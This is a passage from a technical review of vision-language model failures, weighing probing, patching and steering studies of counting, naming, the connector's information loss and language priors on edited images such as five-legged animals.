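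The study concludes that arrow direction and paths are readable from the model's states, but its results support this only weakly. Probes for arrow properties stayed near chance in every layer of the encoder, unlike probes for node color and shape. The study counted a probe as successful if it beat chance by any margin, and it took each layer's score from the best patch in each test set. With 200 drawings and two possible answers, accuracy varies by about 3.5 percentage points through luck alone, so the best of many patches could look informative when none is. The extra label for absent nodes has the opposite effect, lowering scores because a probe that chooses it on these drawings is wrong. On a set of flowcharts, the probes beat chance for every property, while the model scored exactly 50% on direction and paths.

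A weak probe does not prove that the direction is missing either. The probe takes one patch at a time as input, but the arrowhead and the letters on the two nodes may lie in different patches, which the language model can combine through attention. Information about an object can also lie outside the object's own patches. In LLaVA-1.5, Yoshida and colleagues could read a node's properties better from patches of empty white background than from patches on the node. A probe restricted to the node's own tokens would have missed this.

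For some properties, they also checked whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They took every patch where the probe beat chance and replaced its state at the language model's input with an uninformative average. This lowered accuracy on node shape by 52.0 points more than replacing the same number of random patches did, and accuracy on arrow color by 28.8 points more, so those patches clearly matter for the answer. The test could not work for arrow direction because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

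Averaging the tokens can also hide where objects are. Suppose the left token is (1, 0) for a cat and the right token is (0, 1) for a dog. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and it stays the same if the animals change places, even though the separate tokens still show which animal is where. Real tokens also encode some information about position, so averaging usually removes only part of the information about the arrangement.

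This probably explains an odd result in *Response Wide Shut?*. The task was to say whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, probes scored 50.5% on the encoder's output and 49.0% on the connector's, so Chandhok and colleagues concluded that the encoder loses spatial information. But the full model answered 74.0% correctly. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, about chance, so the VLM must have used spatial information in its visual tokens that the probes failed to detect.

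### Grids with hundreds of cells

A probe that keeps the tokens separate can show more clearly where detail is lost. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Grid2Matrix*, 2026) showed models a 512×512-pixel image of a colored grid, assigned each color a number, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. They also trained a small convolutional network, which looks at neighboring patches together, to read the colors from the encoder's output. With three colors, guessing gets about 33% of the cells right.

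| Grid | Cell width in pixels | Qwen3-VL-8B's answer | Probe, Qwen3-VL-8B | Probe, InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 128 | 71.2% | – | – |
| 12×12 | 43 | 35.0% | – | – |
| 32×32 | 16 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 48×48 | 11 | – | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| 64×64 | 8 | – | 54.8% | 69.3% |

In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32×32 pixels. Each cell in the 4×4 grid is therefore 4 tokens wide, yet the model got more than a quarter of the cells wrong. On the 12×12 grid, where it was close to guessing, each cell was about 1.3 tokens wide. Coarse tokens probably didn't cause these errors, since the probe could read much smaller cells perfectly. The 32B version of Qwen3-VL, which uses an encoder of the same type and size, got 62.4% of the cells right on the 12×12 grid.

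However, part of the gap comes from the length of the answer. The model has to write 144 numbers in the right order, and its accuracy generally fell from left to right and from top to bottom, as if it were losing track of position. A question about one cell would be a fairer comparison with the egret.

On finer grids, the encoder loses information or stores it in a form that this probe can't read. With 11-pixel cells, the probe misread more than a quarter of the colors in Qwen's output but only about 1% in InternVL's. Both encoders divide the image into 1,024 patches, so patch size alone doesn't explain the difference. Each encoder also had weak spots in the same parts of the image at every grid size. A small object might be readable in one place and not in another, which could be partly why shifting or resizing an image sometimes corrects an answer.

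These probes read the encoder's output, before Qwen3-VL's connector merges the patches. After the merge, each visual token has to represent four cells of the 32×32 grid. The perfect score shows that the encoder kept all the colors, but not that they reached the language model.

### How much does the connector lose?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured the connector's effect without asking about any particular fact. They took a set of images and found the $k$ most similar images to each one, first by comparing vectors from before the connector and then by comparing vectors from after it. The overlap for an image $x$ is

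$$\mathcal{R}(x,k) = \frac{\left| \mathcal{N}_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{after}}(x,k) \right|}{k} ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of nearest neighbors. If two of an image's three neighbors stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. It was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, a model whose connector compresses 576 vectors into 64, and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A low overlap does not necessarily mean a heavy loss, because a connector can rearrange images without losing anything useful. The researchers tested this by using bird photographs to search a collection for others of the same species. The table gives the percentage of searches with at least one match in the first five results.

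| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest overlap, yet its connector more than doubled the search's success rate. For LLaVA and Idefics2, the success rate fell by about a fifth. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's vectors come to reflect the meaning of the image better, perhaps because its encoder continued to train with the rest of the model.

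LLaVA-1.5's connector lowered the trained probe's accuracy on bird species by only about 5 points, from 92.2% to 87.3%. The search compares whole vectors, so differences in lighting or background count as much as differences in plumage, while a trained probe can pick out the few directions that separate the species. The language model can also learn to select such directions, so the probe is the better guide to what information is available, although the search may better reflect how prominent the species information is.

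Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the connector's output. In one photograph, LLaVA had to read the fifth number, an 8, and answered "18". The patches on that number were among the ten the network reconstructed worst. Across many questions, LLaVA and Idefics2 tended to do worse when the patches with the answer were hard to reconstruct, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. The researchers acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may reflect the limits of the network rather than a loss in the connector. A patch that is hard to reconstruct may also be hard to read for other reasons.

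The connector also seems to preserve most of the geometry. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, it kept at least 95% of the best late-layer score for slant, and Yoshida and colleagues found almost no change across Qwen3-VL's connector. The weaker depth signal at the input of the 8B model in *CueClash* may be an exception. Later layers may also make up for some weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. They found that CLIP's features already give the language model readable information about what an image shows, and that the language model can partly compensate when those features are weaker.

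For objects that cover many tokens, then, most of the identity loss probably happens outside the connector. Small objects could be different, because a connector that merges patches may have to fit the whole bird and its background into one vector. Khosla and colleagues' model lost accuracy on thin text when it merged neighboring patches. A direct test would train the species probe on the same birds at smaller and smaller sizes, before and after the connector, and compare its errors with the model's.

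## Why would the language model fail to use what the tokens contain?

A probe reads a dog's breed directly from the visual tokens, but the model must also carry that information to the answer position and turn it into a word. Retrieval failure occurs when one of these steps fails.

### Two routes to the answer position

The answer position can attend to the visual tokens itself, or the question's tokens can collect the information first and pass it on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls these the direct and the text-mediated pathway, and separates them with activation patching. Suppose the model is asked the same question about a picture of a circle and a picture of a star. The researchers run the model on the circle but overwrite the states at the question's tokens with those from the star run. If the answer changes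 to "star", the model was reading the shape from the question's tokens; if it stays "circle", the model was reading it from the visual tokens.

The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that followed the question's tokens when the researchers overwrote them in every layer.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0 | 3.3 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0 | 91.4 |
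| Say where an object is in the image | 0 | 89.9 |

The model therefore uses the direct route almost exclusively to name an object, which is what the egret question requires. However, the evidence from natural images is limited to only 61 pairs of everyday objects, such as cats and laptops. The route for locating an object depends on the picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model may first have to find the object.

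Listing the possible answers in the prompt also changes the route by which visual information reaches the answer. When the prompt named the four possible shapes, patching the question's tokens began to move the answer toward the other picture's shape, although accuracy stayed at 100%. Rewording the question without listing options had no such effect. Chandhok and colleagues had models pick bird species and dog breeds from a list, so the information may have taken a different route than it does when a model is asked "What type of bird is this?"

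For easy questions, the model can answer without the direct route from the visual tokens to the answer position. When the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to any visual token, Qwen3-VL-4B named objects as well as before. When they also replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question-token states from the original picture, the model still named 81.9% of the objects in natural images. The question tokens had therefore contained the object's identity too, even though the model normally answered from the visual tokens. Blocking a route shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model usually does.

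LLaVA-1.5 seems to need the question's tokens more than patching suggests. Its patching results for naming resemble Qwen's, but blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image cut its accuracy on drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Perhaps the question's tokens carry the shape's location, which the answer position needs to find the shape. Patching couldn't have revealed this because both pictures in a pair had the shape in the same place.

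Retrieval could fail on either route. The answer position might extract only "white bird" from the egret's tokens, or the question's tokens might direct it to the wrong part of the bird. Salazar and colleagues patched only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both pictures, so their results can't show how often either route fails.

### A readable count and a wrong answer

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) made four datasets of 1,170 drawings, each showing one to nine objects. They had four models from the InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL families count the objects, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 92%.

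The researchers trained probes on the state of the last text token to test whether the count reaches the position from which the model generates its answer. Some probes were trained to predict the true count and others to predict the model's own answer. Most types of probe reached F1 scores above 80% for the true count. These scores leveled off in earlier layers, while the probes for the model's answer did best near the last layers. The correct count seems to be available before the model produces its answer.

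However, the objects had a fixed size, so a probe might be detecting the area they cover rather than how many there are. The strips in *ResVision* have the same problem.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then asked whether the two probes read the same part of the state. Each probe has a set of weights for every count, and together these weights define the directions it uses. The comparison, called SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), measures how much two sets of directions overlap:

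$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i .$$

Here $k$ is the number of main directions kept from each probe, and $\rho_i$ is the similarity of the $i$-th best-matching pair of directions, one from each probe, ranging from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). For a state with four numbers, the score is 1 if both probes use only the first two, even if they combine them differently. The score is 0 if one probe uses the first two and the other uses the last two, and 0.5 if they share one number and each also uses one of its own.

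The overlap score was close to zero for the nonlinear probes and higher for the linear probes, though the overlap was still only partial. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the count in directions that are only weakly connected to those it uses to answer.

The low scores may partly reflect the method. Because a state has so many dimensions, different directions can often predict the same thing, and even two probes trained on identical labels might overlap little. The average also includes Qwen3-VL-8B, which counted correctly in over 90% of the images in two datasets. For those datasets, its two probes were trained on nearly the same labels, so a low score would do little to explain why the model makes mistakes.

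A steering test goes further, because it changes the state and checks the answer. If InternVL2-1B answered "4" for five objects, the researchers pushed its state away from the probe's direction for 4 and toward its direction for 5:

$$\tilde x = x + \alpha \cdot \text{RMS}(x) \cdot \frac{w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}} \rVert} .$$

The vectors $w$ are the probe's weights for the two counts, RMS($x$) is the typical size of the numbers in the state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength on drawings with mixed colors and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other datasets. Pushes in random directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it, so the gains didn't come from simply disturbing the state.

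The test shows that the probe's directions can change the answer. It doesn't show that the model had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. Steering toward a randomly chosen wrong count would be a useful control. If the model adopted wrong counts just as readily, the gains would be weak evidence of what it had encoded.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't need the true count. When a separate probe predicted that an answer was wrong, they showed the model its answer and told it that the answer was definitely wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. But InternVL2-1B, the model in the steering test, corrected only about 8–17% of the errors that the probe caught, and guessing at random among the other eight counts would correct 12.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25–61%, which is better evidence that it could retrieve the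 count on a second try.

### Recognizing the object too late to recall a fact

Some questions about a picture require a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as the name of an actor's spouse. The model has to recognize the actor and then recall the fact. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, tested recall separately. They asked each model to name the person, landmark, logo or painting in a picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. Then they asked factual questions about those subjects, once with the picture and once with the name in the text.

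LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 27.6% of the questions correctly from pictures and 45.3% from names. The gap between the two was 12.1 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4.3 for Qwen2-VL. When the question was about a spouse or a parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how language models recall facts. When a prompt contains a name, multi-layer perceptrons in the early layers add facts about that entity at the name's tokens. If the model recognizes a face only in the middle layers, the early layers that would have added those facts have already run.

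Cohen and colleagues estimated when recognition finishes by swapping the visual tokens between two pictures at different layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, a swap in the first half usually made the model name the other picture's subject. From about layer 20 on, the swap no longer changed the name, so the model had by then moved the information it needed to later positions. In two related models, the swap stopped changing the name at layers 17 and 24.

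Venhoff and colleagues trained probes on the question's tokens to identify 50 kinds of object. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recall facts from an object's picture about as well as from its name, the probes did well at every layer.

These probes show when an object's identity reaches the question's tokens, which can be much later than when the visual tokens first contain it. Chandhok and colleagues' probe could already identify dog breeds from LLaVA-1.5's connector, so "late recognition" in LLaVA may be partly a delay in moving information that the visual tokens contained from the start.

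Venhoff and colleagues tested the explanation on questions that a LLaVA model got wrong when shown the picture but its original language model got right when given the name. They copied the outputs of the language model's early perceptrons into the VLM, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16%. The comparison somewhat favors the first method, because they chose the positions that most increased the likelihood of the language model's answer, which was the correct one.

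A simpler remedy is to have the model name or describe the object before answering. Once the name is in the text, the early layers can process it like any other name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without this step. The text columns show results for the language model that the VLM was built on, or for Gemma itself.

| Model | Picture | Picture, reasoning first | Name in text | Name in text, reasoning first |
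|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 18 | 30 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 | 37 | 44 | 45 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 48 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 43 | 30 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 46 | 40 | 41 |

Most models gained more from reasoning first with pictures than with names, as the explanation predicts. But Gemma gained 6 points with pictures and 1 with names even though it had no gap to close, so reasoning first probably helps in other ways too.

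One of Cohen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account. In two LLaVA models, they froze the visual tokens in an early layer and found that the models could still name some entities. If late recognition causes the loss of facts, these entities should have had a smaller gap between pictures and names. Their gap was slightly larger than that of the remaining entities, at 18.2 points versus 15.4 in one model and 18.3 versus 17.0 in the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens identify the entity early but the information still reaches the question's tokens late.

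Moving visual information to earlier layers also does little for factual recall. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) copied the visual tokens' later states back into earlier layers of three models. Accuracy over five tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. But on factual recall, the three models gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

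In all of these studies of factual recall, the model identifies the object but fails to recall a fact about it. Such a model would recognize the egret but not recall where egrets nest. BLIP-2's answer, "white", is a failure at the earlier step of identifying the object. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) treats unrecognized objects and unrecalled facts as separate kinds of error, and the two shouldn't be counted together as evidence about misnamed objects.

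### An object that is attended but misnamed

A model may also lack a name for what it sees, as LLaVA may for many dog breeds. *VLMs Need Words* tests a related problem by asking the model to match a marked shape to one of four shapes in a second image. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time with common shapes such as stars, but only 57.1% with unfamiliar squiggles. Directly comparing the squiggles' visual tokens in the best layer gave the right match 86.1% of the time.

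After Qwen3-VL-2B was taught arbitrary names for the squiggles, its matching accuracy rose from 29.0%, close to guessing, to 62.8% with random strings as names and 86.0% with ordinary nouns. Training the model on matching itself, instead of teaching it names, raised accuracy to 98.7% on new squiggles and also worked for mazes it had never seen.

Missing names probably aren't the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) finds that errors in recognizing fine-grained categories come from a combination of causes, including visual features that don't separate the categories well, weak links between those features and category names, and uneven knowledge of rare categories. The first is a problem with the tokens themselves, so retrieval failure is only part of the explanation even within one benchmark.

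The table shows what each mechanism predicts if a model attends to an egret and calls it a heron.

| Mechanism | Where a probe should find "egret" | What should correct the name |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost on the way | In the visual tokens but not at the answer position | Swapping in states from a successful run along the route that the question uses |
| Misaligned readout | At the answer position as well | Pushing the state along the probe's "egret" direction |
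| Late recognition | At the answer position, but only in the last layers | Making the bird's identity available earlier |
| No learned name | In the visual tokens, if the probe learned from labeled egrets | Teaching the language model the name without changing the image encoder |

Late recognition is the least likely of these to explain a wrong name. It would mainly cause the model to name the egret correctly and then get the next fact wrong. Prompting the model to name the bird first wouldn't help here, because it gets the name itself wrong.

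None of the experiments on these mechanisms tests a case like the misnamed egret. Salazar and colleagues excluded wrong answers, and Cohen and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both excluded misidentified objects. El-Shangiti and colleagues studied errors directly, but only in counting. Chandhok and colleagues tested naming, but they only probed the model's states and did not alter them. A direct test would start with photographs of birds that a model misnames even though a probe can identify them from the visual tokens. Researchers could then steer the model's state at the answer position toward the species the probe predicts, without using the correct label, and count how many names become correct.

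## Do language priors override what the model has seen?

Language priors give a model no particular reason to call an egret a heron, but they can supply the number of legs on a chicken. Once the model recognizes the bird, it can answer "two legs" without using visual information about the legs. To test whether these priors override what the visual tokens contain, researchers edit images of familiar things so that the expected answer is wrong.

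### Familiar things with an unfamiliar count

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also changed the number of stripes, circles or curves in shoe and car logos, and wrote code to draw altered flags, chess positions and game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" This is the benchmark on which enlarging images helped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

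The five models in the main test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, answered every question about the unedited images correctly. On the benchmark's own images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%. The table gives their average accuracy in each category and how often they gave the expected but wrong answer.

| Images | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
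| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The illusions raise the average, because they come with yes-or-no questions and half of them are unedited. Without them it would be 11.4%.

A perfect score on the unedited images shows that the models know how many legs a puma has, but they could have answered from memory without counting. The fall from 100% to 17% therefore doesn't measure how well they would have counted if they had no expectation about the number. The edits are easy to see, since people who saw an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

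In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from the picture. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one odd cell, and the model has to say what that cell contains. Of the models' wrong answers, 56% fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Training text can't have taught them what to expect in a grid the researchers had just invented, so "language prior" is too narrow a name for some of these errors.

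Newer models vary widely. The *Seed2.0* page, published in February 2026 by the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed AI team, lists results for this benchmark and for CountBench, which tests counting objects in ordinary images.

| Model | Benchmark of edited images | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |

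By late April, ByteDance Seed had added GPT-5.4 at 42.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.5% and an updated Seed2.0 Lite at 80.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could count objects in ordinary images, so a general inability to count doesn't explain their low scores on edited ones. But a whole object is probably easier to pick out than a fifth leg behind four others. The other models' higher scores don't reveal the cause either, since those models may encode the edit better or rely less on language priors.

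### Does the encoder register the extra leg?

Vo and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones. They used a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has half a billion parameters, and tested the probe on 696 new images. For comparison, they repeated the test with drawings of four or five rectangles, which have no usual number. The table gives the percentage correct, and guessing would score 50%.

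| | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe on the connector's output | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Model's answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but that the language model overrides it with memorized knowledge.

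The probe might have detected the editing instead of the leg. In the benchmark, an image generator draws a normal animal, then edits in the extra leg. If the researchers made the probe's images the same way, the five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing, which can leave traces in texture or sharpness. The probe still scored 96.0% when it saw only the lower half of each animal, so it wasn't relying on the background, but the traces could be on the legs too. Editing some four-legged animals without changing their legs would be a good control.

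Even if the encoder does represent the leg, prior override may be the wrong explanation for this model's errors. The model got only 65.5% on the rectangles, although a probe could read their number almost perfectly and there was no prior expectation to override it. That looks like retrieval failure. Weakening the expectation by cropping the images to the legs didn't make the model more accurate either. It said "four" for only 78.3% of the five-legged animals, but its overall accuracy fell to 42.0%.

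Vo and colleagues also made attention maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, an Audi logo has five rings instead of four. In the last layer, the model attended strongly to all five rings, but it answered "4". Maps for flags, three-legged animals and patterned grids look similar.

These maps are a few examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often attention fell on the edited part. They also took the attention from the digit in the model's answer. The model computes this attention after choosing the digit, so the maps may show where it looked afterwards. And five rings can receive attention without the model detecting that there are five.

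### Reading the count at each layer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (June 2026) tracked the count through the layers of the language model. They used probes, small neural networks that each read the state at the answer position in one layer and assign a probability to each count from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly, so the probes couldn't have learned to recognize traces of editing.

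Zhou and colleagues then ran the probes on the edited images from Vo and colleagues. For a three-legged ostrich, a probe might give "three" a probability of 60% in a middle layer, while later probes favor "two". They looked for this pattern in the answers that followed the expectation. To count, the true number had to get more than 50% in an intermediate layer before the expected number moved ahead and stayed there, and that layer's probe had to be more than 90% accurate on new photographs. Of these answers, 49.8% met both criteria for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

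In these cases the true count seems to have reached the answer position and then been overridden by the expected one. But the probes had several layers at which they could pass 50%, and their readings on single images fluctuated a lot. It would help to know how often a count that is neither true nor expected, such as "four" for the ostrich, also passes 50% at some layer. If that were common, many of the apparent successes would be noise.

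The remaining cases, about half for the smaller model and three-eighths for the larger one, never passed the test. The models may have encoded the edit too weakly in these cases, or a probe trained on whole objects may not work well for legs and stripes.

### Does a change inside the model change the answer?

A count might be readable and still have no effect on the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking the same question about the normal and edited versions of 197 images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal images it counted correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

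For each pair $p$ and layer $l$, they calculated how far the edit moved the probe's reading toward the true count, and how far it moved the model's own output:

$$u_{p,l} = s^{\text{edited}}_{p,l} - s^{\text{normal}}_{p,l}, \qquad M_p = t^{\text{edited}}_p - t^{\text{normal}}_p .$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score for the count shown in the edited image minus its score for the usual count, and $t$ is the same difference in the model's output scores. For the ostrich, each is the score for "three" minus the score for "two". A general preference for "two" cancels out if it is equally strong for both images.

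They then fitted a line for each layer,

$$M_p = a + \beta_l\, \hat u_{p,l} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat u$ is the internal change in standard deviations, $\varepsilon$ is the part that the line doesn't explain, and the constant $a$ can differ between topics such as animals and flags. The slope $\beta$ shows how much more the output changes in pairs where the internal change is larger. Averaged over layers 12 to 23, the internal change had a slope of 0.123. Over layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, the slope was 0.876. Since the output scores are logarithmic, an internal change one standard deviation larger goes with odds for the true count that rise by a further 13% in the middle layers, compared with 140% in the late ones.

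Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA-1.6 model showed the same late rise, but it began at different depths. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can represent the edit well before it has much effect on the answer.

Some of the rise would appear in any model, because the last layers' states at the answer position directly determine the output. The low slope in the middle layers is more informative, but it may be partly due to measurement error. Noise in measuring the internal change pulls the slope toward zero, and the probes' accuracy rose sharply only after layer 16. The first few "middle" layers may look disconnected from the output because the probes there are poor.

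### What the state swaps locate

To test for cause and effect, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the normal image and replaced only the state at the answer position with the state from a run on the edited image, one layer at a time. They measured how far each swap moved the output toward the edited image's count.

Swaps in early and middle layers had very little effect. The effect was 0.067 after layer 26, jumped to 0.223 after layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. The researchers then tested layer 27's attention step and perceptron separately. The effect was 0.067 for a swap just before the attention step and 0.227 for a swap just after it, and the perceptron that follows added nothing.

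Swapping the state at the answer position before layer 27's attention step has little effect, because that position still has to read from the normal image's tokens. A state swapped in after the step already includes what layer 27 read from the edited image. So about half of the edit's total effect on the answer passes through that one attention step.

The jump at layer 27 goes toward the true count, so it shows where visual evidence enters. It doesn't show where an expectation overrides that evidence. Finding the source of the expected answer takes other experiments, such as patching runs on the blue banana and searching for attention heads that supply "yellow".

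Swapping in the last layer's state makes the output identical to that for the edited image, so 0.301 is also the average effect of the edit itself. Adding a leg or a stripe therefore raised the odds of the true count over the usual one by only about 35%. If the usual count had been 100 times as likely as the true one, it would still be about 74 times as likely after the edit.

The visual signal is already weak by the time it reaches the output, so this doesn't look like a strong signal being overridden at the last moment by an even stronger expectation. The tokens may have encoded the edit poorly, attention may have retrieved too little of it, or the expectation may have suppressed the signal along the way. The average could also come from a few pairs with a large effect and many with none.

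### Answers that survive blur

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether answers change when the detail disappears. They blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognizable, and counted how many answers stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers stayed the same for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6.

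On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers take this as a sign that benchmarks reward models for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

A model that uses sharp images properly could produce figures close to the RePOPE results. Suppose a model answers 93% of 1,000 questions correctly. The correct answer to half of the questions is "no", and the model says "no" whenever it can't make anything out. Under heavy blur it says "no" to everything, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The 500 answers that were already "no" on the sharp images stay the same, and 93% of them are right.

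The blur test does show what a model relies on once the evidence is gone. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B said that some cows were eating hay, when the correct answer was grains. It kept this answer as the image got blurrier, but its explanation shifted from what was visible to what cows usually eat. Hay is a reasonable guess when the image is blurred, but we can't tell whether the model ignored the grains in the sharp image or couldn't make them out.

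### Filling a gap or overriding the evidence

A defender of the resolution account can make the same point about all of these edited images. If the fifth leg is only weakly encoded, the language prior fills a gap rather than overriding anything.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. For a five-legged dog,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})} = e - b ,$$

where $e$ is how strongly the visual tokens favor five legs and $b$ is how strongly the model expected four. Suppose the tokens fit five legs 20 times as well as four, and the model starts out believing that four is 1,000 times as likely. Then four is still 50 times as likely, and a system that used its evidence perfectly would say "four". If the tokens fit five legs a million times as well, the evidence should win easily, and a model that still says "four" is overriding it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so a high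 rate of expected answers can't tell them apart.

One way to separate the effect of language priors from that of coarse visual detail is to change the expectation and leave the image alone. Vo and colleagues did this by naming the subject in the question, such as "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle". On the chess images, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 15.6%. The images had enough detail for the model to count correctly under the neutral wording, so a lack of detail can't explain the answers it lost. On the edited animals, its accuracy was 0.2% with either wording, too low to show a drop.

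The opposite test is to weaken the expectation. If the model was overriding good evidence, it should now answer correctly, whereas if it was filling a gap, it should make a different guess. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of expected answers fell by 40.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 21.1 points. So roughly half of the abandoned answers became other wrong answers, although removing the background also changes what the encoder receives.

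The split was even clearer when the researchers showed two models labeled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Expected answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.2 → 8.3 | 97.3 → 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 → 60.8 | 79.7 → 30.4 |

o4-mini mostly gave up the expected answer but still couldn't produce the right one. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were neither, which is hard to square with a correct count waiting behind a strong expectation. GPT-4.1's results look more like override. But three-quarters of the edited animals were five-legged mammals, so it could have reached 60.8% by guessing "five" for most of them.

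There is better evidence that some models' tokens do contain the extra leg. Molmo-72B, which can mark objects with coordinates before counting them, was right for 90.1% of the animals when it marked their legs, compared with 48.9% overall. The model was not required to mark the legs, so the images where it did may have been easier. Marking hardly helped with logos, where accuracy stayed at 9.5%.

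Training the language model provides a similar test. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs from the benchmark without changing its image encoder, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Unless the model had memorized the training pictures, many of the edits must have been readable from the visual tokens.

### Illusions with matched controls

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures that trigger an expectation with pictures that show the same difference without triggering it. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal target circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models were probably trained on many texts stating that the targets are equal. The researchers changed such illusions so that the targets really differed, and made control pictures without the surrounding shapes.

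They asked each question in two opposite forms ("same?" and "different?") and counted an answer only if both replies were right, so random guessing would score 25%. They summarized the results in a ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{fall in accuracy on illusions}}{\text{fall in accuracy on controls}} ,$$

where each fall is the difference between the original and the changed pictures.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Control, original | Control, changed | $R$ |
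|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 | 0.70 |

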